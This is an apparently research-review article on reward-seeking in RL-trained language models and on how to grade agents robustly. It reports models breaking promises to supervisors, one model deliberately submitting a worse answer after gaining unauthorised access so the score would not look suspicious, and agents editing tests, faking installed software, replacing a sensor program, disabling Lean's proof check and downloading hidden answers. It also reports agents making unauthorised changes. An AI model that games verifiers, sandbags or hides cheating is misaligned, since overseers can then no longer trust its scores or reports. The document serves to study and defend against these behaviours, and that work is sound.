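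The promise task was also used to test honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work. New documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
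|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds that the model would break its promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. In one example, the late model recalled that OpenAI's leadership considered any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, promised not to use the tool, and used it anyway.

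The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught the model to lie. Documents in which the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect and nearly stopped the behaviour. Comparing the two copies shows how much the model's honesty depended on the grader. A developer who saw only the honest copy might conclude that the model had become honest. The researchers found a similar pattern when a model had to choose whether to falsify a regulatory report.

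### How reliable the measurement is

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. In the comparison between the grader and users, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model did. The researchers suggest that training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

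Differences in how convincing the documents are could make any single model seem too loyal to one party, but they can't easily explain a change between checkpoints given the same documents. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the increase.

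The trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints hadn't been through safety training, so the figures don't apply to the released version of o3. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked, and a more capable model might notice that someone had planted the beliefs.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may not have learned to seek reward, or the test may have failed to detect that it did. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

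Tests on a model's internal state don't require planting beliefs in the model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments that were easy to hack differently from those that weren't. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The model was therefore using information about the grader, but an agent might do that without making reward its goal.

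### When reward-seeking spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because seeking reward can work in almost all environments while a narrow habit works in only a few.

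A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training has 10 steps, divided equally among several environments, and a strategy doubles in strength at each step where it works. A habit that works in only one environment starts with a strength of 100, while seeking reward starts at 1 but works in every environment.

| Environments | Final strength of each habit | Final strength of reward-seeking |
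|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,400 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,024 |

With one or two environments, the habits remain dominant because they started out stronger. When there are five or more, training reinforces each habit too rarely to keep it stronger than reward-seeking. The more careful toy model in *Physics of RL* behaves similarly. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, training on enough different environments can make it dominant by the end.

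But doing what the user wants is also a general strategy. If it earns as much reward as reward-seeking, both double at every step, so neither gains on the other. Variety alone therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't favour reward-seeking over doing what the user wants. Environments with flawed graders do favour reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader earns more than one that does the intended task. The strategies a model happens to try first can also determine what it eventually learns, a "rich-get-richer" effect described in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*.

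### Does reward become the goal?

The results bear on Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent but need not become its goal. For comparison, a breeder could produce dogs that sit on command by breeding only from dogs that sit, without ever giving any of them a biscuit. The dogs would then have no reason to want biscuits. On this view, reward works like the breeder's choice, and it is a mistake to assume that the model experiences it as a treat.

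Some people object that certain learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the highest-reward policy, even if that means seizing the button. Turner replies that these proofs assume the agent tries everything often enough. A person who understands addiction can decide never to try a drug, however rewarding it would be, and an agent could avoid the button for the same reason.

A stronger objection is that a model can learn to do whatever it expects to earn reward. This strategy works in almost every training environment, and works better as the model gets better at predicting its graders. The objection is compatible with Turner's account of training. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, and a model succeeds by thinking about its grader, training will strengthen those thoughts. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot had no such thoughts to strengthen, but a language model has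 been trained on a great deal of text about graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins.

The o3 results support that objection. Ordinary capability training made the model more willing to side with its grader against its developers, even though the training made no attempt to make it care about the grader. This makes it hard to argue that developers can ignore the possibility. But the results also support Turner's view that reward doesn't automatically become the goal. The early checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader, although it had already been through some reinforcement learning, and the effect varied between tasks.

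Following the grader's preferences also doesn't prove that a model wants reward for its own sake. The model might want to please the grader, or it might be protecting some other goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change that goal. The experiment counts both as reward-seeking. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that current models probably try to please the grader without a hidden motive. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which studies o3's reasoning, is less sure and says "we can't tell what it is".

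The difference matters because the two kinds of model could act very differently once unsupervised. A model that protects another goal has no reason to keep satisfying a grader that can no longer affect it, while one that seeks only approval may have no clear aim at all. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several similar things a model might pursue. A model that aims to do well in training and evaluations, for instance, will usually act like one that seeks reward.

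### What an act of tampering shows

Tampering looks like direct evidence that an agent wants reward, but an agent can tamper out of habit. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking, which is something a model does, from reward-seeking, which is a reason for doing it. Either can occur without the other:

| | Reasons about what earns reward | Doesn't reason about reward |
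|---|---|---|
| **Hacks** | Writes code that only passes the tests, because it expects this to score well | Drives a boat in circles to hit the same targets, with no concept of reward |
| **Doesn't hack** | Considers doing so, but expects the grader to notice | Solves the problem as intended |

A model that refrains from tampering may therefore still be seeking reward, and a reward-seeking model may even accept a lower score. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it tested in 2026, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader who saw only the score would have had no reason to suspect cheating.

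How much an act of tampering reveals depends on how likely the agent would have been to do it anyway. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model seeks reward, and that such a model would tamper 90% of the time. If the task closely resembles training tasks in which tampering worked, a model with only a learned habit might tamper 60% of the time. Seeing it tamper then raises the probability of reward-seeking to

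(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

If the task requires a tampering method unlike anything in training, habit alone might lead to tampering only 3% of the time, and the probability that an agent that tampers is seeking reward rises to 88%. Finding a new way to tamper is therefore much better evidence of reward-seeking than repeating an old one.

The link between editing tests and siding with the grader can be weak. Redwood Research trained two models on programming tasks, and both learned to edit the files containing their tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how strongly each model sided with the grader on one coding style. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 afterwards. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, which comes from another developer, it rose only from 2 to 15. The two final figures aren't strictly comparable,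 because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership and may have meant less to Kimi. But Redwood's researchers had independently got the impression that Kimi had learned to seek reward more slowly.

The evidence of reward seeking is stronger for the model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments, because a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain its attacks on outside systems. It also behaved well in tests without a clear grader, as one would expect if it misbehaved only when there was a score to gain. But it could instead have learned to be ruthless whenever a task resembled its training environments, and to behave well elsewhere. Researchers could test this by changing only what the model believes its grader rewards. If it is seeking reward, its behaviour should change to match that belief, whereas a habit tied to the type of task should persist.

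## Grading agents by the final state of their environment

Checking whether an agent has done a task can be much simpler than finding out what it is pursuing, which takes careful experiments. In state-based grading, after the agent stops, a program called a verifier compares the database, files or application with the end state that the task requires. The agent's own account of its work doesn't count, so if it reports that there is an apricot on the plate and the plate is empty, it gets no credit.

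The best-known benchmark of this kind, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by a language model, and uses tools to look up and change records. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that the benchmark's developers write a correct sequence of tool calls, and the state those calls produce becomes the target. An agent can make different calls as long as it ends in an equivalent state. In the original airline and retail tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent's messages also had to contain certain information, which a program checked for by matching text.

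### One task from start to score

The current version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains: airline, retail, telecom and banking. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking tasks, which are new. The agent must search 698 documents about a fictional bank's products and procedures to learn the rules and to discover some of the agent's own tools.

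In one task, a customer called Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The card has an unpaid balance of $75. The model playing the customer has instructions to pay this from a checking account if the agent brings it up, and to keep the card if the agent offers to waive the fee, but never to ask for a waiver. A correct run goes like this:

1. The agent verifies the customer's identity and logs that it has done so.
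2. It looks for disputed transactions and replacement cards on order, and finds the $75 balance.
3. With the customer's agreement, it pays the balance.
4. It checks whether the bank recorded a reason for closing this card in the past year, in which case it shouldn't make an offer.
5. It asks why the customer wants to leave, and records the reason.
6. It sees that the customer has had the card for three years. The bank's rules allow a waiver after two, so it offers one, and the customer accepts.

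The verifier then looks for these changes in the database:

| Record | Before | Required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card balance | $75 | $0 |
| Reason for wanting to close the card | None on file | Annual fee |
| Annual fee waiver | None | Until 14 November 2026, for loyalty |
| Card | Open | Open |

An agent that closes the card, as the customer asked, fails the task. An agent also fails if it promises a waiver but doesn't apply it, however convincing it sounds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used the previous version of the benchmark to study such false reports of success, because the benchmark's scores don't depend on the agent's wording.

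These tasks were hard for the models of early 2026. GPT-5.2 did best, passing 25.5% of them on a single attempt. When Shi and colleagues gave the models all the documents they needed, the best result rose only to 39.7%.

The method depends on a correct target state. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the τ-bench airline tasks lists answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring cancellations that the policy prohibited. An agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement says the new version corrects wrong expected actions in the older tasks, many of which outside auditors found. For the banking tasks, two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each target state.

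### When the agent can alter the state

In τ-bench, the agent can reach the database only through the bank's tools. Agents that work in a terminal usually have much more control over what the verifier will examine. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, describe a task in which the agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents that the researchers had told to cheat found three ways to pass without a working display:

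- They installed empty packages with the names of the required software.
- They started a dummy process with the name of the display server.
- They replaced the program that lists the available resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

The third is input tampering. The verifier used that program as its sensor, and the agent made the program report a display that didn't exist.

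Zeng and colleagues told three models to look for such shortcuts in 1,860 terminal tasks, without showing them the verifiers. The models found at least one shortcut in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found one in 47 of the 89 tasks. These figures show how many tasks an agent can cheat on, but not how often agents cheat unprompted.

### Grading in a fresh workspace

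One defence is to grade the work in a workspace the agent has never used. Zeng and colleagues automate this by running a known correct solution and listing the files it changes. After the agent stops, the system copies only the files on that list into a new workspace, which has its own copy of the verifier, so a fake system program is not copied unless it is on the list.

The first version of the list is deliberately generous, so tampered files can still get through. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The system copied the whole project folder, including test files that the agent could have rewritten. Zeng and colleagues therefore follow separation with a loop in which one model attacks the verifier and another repairs it:

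1. The attacker reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of files to copy.
3. A reviewer rejects repairs that weaken the test or change the task.
4. The system checks that known honest solutions still pass, and that a model can still solve the task from the instructions alone.
5. The attacker starts again on the repaired version.

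In the Astropy task, the first repair copied only the file the agent was supposed to fix. The attacker used that file to disable the function the tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, and the attacker found a way to overwrite that too. Against the final version, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to cheat, even though it could read the verifier's code. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version that a model had repaired only once, based on attacks collected beforehand.

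The point of the study was to see whether a weaker model could protect a verifier against stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna did the attacking and repairing on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then told three stronger models to cheat:

| Attacker | What it can see | Original task | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Task only | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
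| Claude Opus 5 | Task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Task only | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Task and verifier code | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Task and verifier code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Task and verifier code | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

Separation alone did little against attackers that could read the verifier, and these attackers still succeeded in 40–63% of attempts after the repairs. Many benchmarks are public, so an agent may have seen the verifier's code in training or be able to look it up. Without access to the code, Opus 5's success rate fell from 93.1% to 0% on tasks about writing fast GPU programs, but only from 90.1% to 35.1% on SETA, a large set of automatically generated terminal tasks.

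A verifier can also become harder to fool by rejecting honest work. When the researchers left out the reviewer and the checks on honest solutions, Opus 5's success rate at cheating with the code in view fell a little further, to 57.5%. But its success rate when doing the Terminal-Bench tasks honestly was only 71.2%, compared with 91.2% under the full method.

The study is weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attackers, also judged which attacks counted. The gap between Luna and the three attackers is only a rough guide to how today's repairs would hold up against much stronger future models.

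### Full marks from an isolated verifier

Even a well-isolated verifier has to take some input from the agent. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes two runs in which an agent got full marks without touching the verifier.

In the first, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof. The agent switched off the kernel's check with a setting in its source files, then submitted an invalid proof. The verifier rebuilt the project from scratch in its own environment, but it used the agent's source files, so it also used the agent's setting.

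In one task, an agent had to work out which records in a telecom company's files referred to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Its submission passed all ten tests because the answers were correct. Another agent solved the same task from the records it had been given and got the same score.

BenchShield tracks how information and control pass from the agent to the score, and checks seven boundaries along the way. Zheng and colleagues also estimated how far a separate environment for the verifier would help with each:

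| Boundary | Example of a violation | Does a separate environment help? |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | It reads hidden answers | Mostly |
| What it can change | It edits the tests | Mostly |
| What it hands over | An undeclared file enters the verifier with its work | Mostly |
| Where the score comes from | The system reads the score from a file the agent can edit | Mostly |
| What happens after an error | The verifier crashes and the run passes | No |
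| What carries over between runs | A log reveals protected information to a later run | Partly |
| What the result means | Copied answers count as a solution | No |

For each of the first four, a separate environment would close the route in 82–95% of the tasks where agents had used it.

BenchShield does its first analysis before any agent runs. It traces everything the agent could control, and all information the agent shouldn't have, through the task's files and programs to see where each could end up. For the Lean task, it finds a path from the agent's source files to the rebuild that determines the score. With five attempts per task combined, the analysis found 77–100% of the complete exploit routes that human annotators had identified in three benchmarks, while BenchJack, an earlier scanner, found 23–94%. On the hardest of the three, a single BenchShield attempt found 66% on average.

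A loophole in a task doesn't mean a particular agent used it, so BenchShield also records what happens during each run, such as which files the agent changed and what reached the verifier. Language models judge what can't be determined from the log, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers. The models can add labels to the record but can't change the logged events.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 144 runs:

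| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run on a task with a loophole | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Run that exploits the loophole | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% leaves out the 18 runs without a verdict. Counting those as failures gives 84%. BenchShield never certified an exploit as a valid run, which matters more to a benchmark's operator than the accuracy. But the exploits were replays of runs that people had already identified, so the test doesn't show how well the system would recognise a new kind of exploit.

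A language model that saw only the transcript and the score was right 36% of the time, which is strangely low for a yes-or-no judgement. The language-model judge in *EvilGenie*, by contrast, was very good at recognising clear cases of hacking. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much the extra records help.

### Side effects, forbidden means and luck

The copied telecom answers show that a correct end state can hide how the agent got there. It can also hide what else the agent did. Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and it cancels that meeting and then the whole series. A verifier that checks only whether the meeting is gone will pass the assistant. Comparing the entire database with a target, as τ-bench does, would catch this mistake. It would still miss a harmful change that the agent later reversed, or an email to the wrong person if the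 database doesn't record emails.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks that checks every change instead. If W is the set of changes the agent made and A is the set that the user's request authorised, the unauthorised changes are

W \ A,

meaning everything in W that isn't in A. A program also replays the changes in order to see whether the agent reached the goal. In 2,211 runs by 11 models, agents reached the goal 89.2% of the time, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change.

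That 12.8% overstates the problem because it includes 45 tasks, out of 201, in which the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question before doing anything. These tasks set no goal for the end state, so every run counted as successful. In the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Success rates are still a poor guide to side effects. Overall, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often, at 87.6% and 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

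An agent can also break the rules and still leave the environment in the right final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". Examples include skipping a required policy check or inventing a communication. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that paper's estimate that 27–78% of successes on τ-bench involved a procedural violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had received full marks.

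These numbers depend heavily on which rule violations are counted. The most common violation in *Willful Disobedience* was sending the customer a message and using a tool in the same turn. The benchmark's instructions prohibited this, but it rarely matters. A developer who wants to know how often agents do something harmful would need to separate such cases from skipped identity checks.

An agent can break the rules and still reach the correct final state by luck. In the credit card task, the agent is supposed to check for disputed transactions before going any further. The customer has none, so an agent that skips the check can still reach the correct balances and fee waiver. Unless the database records lookups, the final state will be the same as if the agent had checked. Test designers can expose this with a second version of the task in which the customer has a dispute, because an agent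 that skips the check will then fail.

Repeating a task reveals a different kind of luck, where an agent passes on some attempts and fails on others. With one search method, GPT-5.2 passed 24.7% of the banking tasks on an average attempt but only 13.4% on all four, so almost half of its single-attempt score came from tasks it sometimes failed. But repetition doesn't catch an agent that skips the same check every time if skipping it never changes the final state.

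### A chess game with an unclear rule

To penalise forbidden means, an evaluator has to define what is forbidden. That definition can change both an agent's behaviour and its score, as it did in Hoang's chess test, where only a win scored a point. Judged by the final state of the board, GPT-6 Astra earned 19 points in the 20 games where it secretly used an engine, and none in the 5 where a definition of "your own ability" led it to play without one.

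The first set of scores measured the engine's ability and the second measured the model's, so a developer who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the definition had made the model much worse at chess.

Hoang then searched for a shorter fix. He tried 41 wordings three times each and tested the best five in ten new games. None of the wordings mentioned the engine. Changing "your ability" to "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to 1 game in 10. Linking the original phrase to a file that read "Your own knowledge" reduced it to 3 in 10.

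Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that results from the original prompt don't show which one the model did, since its training had taught it to use tools. One reader replied that this distinction doesn't help much in practice, because people need an AI to do what they mean before they have tried every wording. Both readings of the evidence seem right to me, but Hoang's is about whether the model cheated and the reader's is about whether anyone can rely on it.

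### Planting the loophole

Evaluators can avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance which actions count as hacks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a simulated file system to existing text games and planting loopholes in it. Every action passes through a program that applies a fixed rule, h(o, a). The rule returns 1 if action a, taken after observation o, uses a planted loophole, and 0 otherwise.

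They planted four kinds of loophole and tested 12 models on 21 games, playing three games in a row each time. The table shows the average share of these three-game runs in which a model used the loophole:

| Loophole | What triggers the rule | Runs with a hack |
|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | Reading it | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | Exploiting it | 34.8% |
| File containing the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 17.5% |
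| File whose contents the opponent will see | Writing to it | 3.8% |

The bug in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, lets players put a larger disk on a smaller one. An agent that exploits it ends with every disk on the correct peg, so a check of the final state would pass it, but the planted rule catches the illegal move.

In separate experiments with five models, hacking generally became more common as the puzzles got harder. Forbidding hacking in the prompt reduced it but didn't stop it. Some models also played ten games of Wordle with a memory of earlier games, and once a model had read the hidden solution in one game, it almost always did so in later games.

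How often a model exploited one loophole was a poor predictor of how often it exploited another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs, while GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and the solution file in 10%. A model's average across loopholes therefore depends on which ones the designers planted.

The rule detects the action exactly but doesn't show why the agent took it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Their standard prompt doesn't tell the agent to stay out of other files, so it leaves some of the same doubt as the phrase "your ability" in the chess test.

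### State, process or both

The three ways of grading have different costs:

| What the grader checks | Main advantage | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Allows any route to the goal, and is cheap to repeat | Misses forbidden means and luck | Writing a correct target and protecting the state |
| Process | Catches copied answers and skipped checks | May penalise harmless or original methods | Complete logs, clear rules and someone to judge unclear cases |
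| Both | Separates success from rule-breaking | Still depends on the target and the rules being right | All of the above |

Some benchmarks now combine several checks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) specifies the changes each task requires, the side effects it forbids, the policies the agent must follow and what the agent must tell the user. A run passes only if it satisfies the checks on the database, side effects and conversation.

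Reporting goal completion and unauthorised changes separately can be more useful than giving one verdict. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested an instruction to ask for confirmation before making changes. The instruction reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but it also lowered their rate of reaching the goal by 13–17 percentage points. A grader that checked only the goal would have recorded the lower success rate and missed the reduction in unauthorised changes.

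Checking the process costs more than checking the final state. BenchShield's automatic checks take less than two minutes per run and need no language model, but its full analysis costs $5 to $10 per run. Auditing 10,000 runs would cost $50,000 to $100,000, while auditing a random 5% of them would cost $2,500 to $5,000. If 1% of the runs involved cheating, that sample would contain about five examples, which is probably enough to reveal a loophole but not to correct every score.

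There is a theoretical reason to pay for at least some audits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study reinforcement learning in which a verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then

p(1 − q).

Suppose that during training p rises from 50% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 50%. The reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 35%.

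Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers if the record's only information about correctness comes from that verifier. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, so the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. But if someone independently checks some of the accepted answers, the developers can use the results to correct training. In the paper's experiments, including one with a language model, this led to fewer wrong answers that the verifier accepted and more correct answers.

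An agent trained on audits may learn to evade them, as happened with the detector in REALab. An audit of the final answer can also miss that the agent used a forbidden method to reach it, as with the copied telecom answers. Unlike decoupled approval, a reward for the end state still gives the agent an incentive to fake that state. Developers who train on some of these checks therefore need to keep others for evaluation only.
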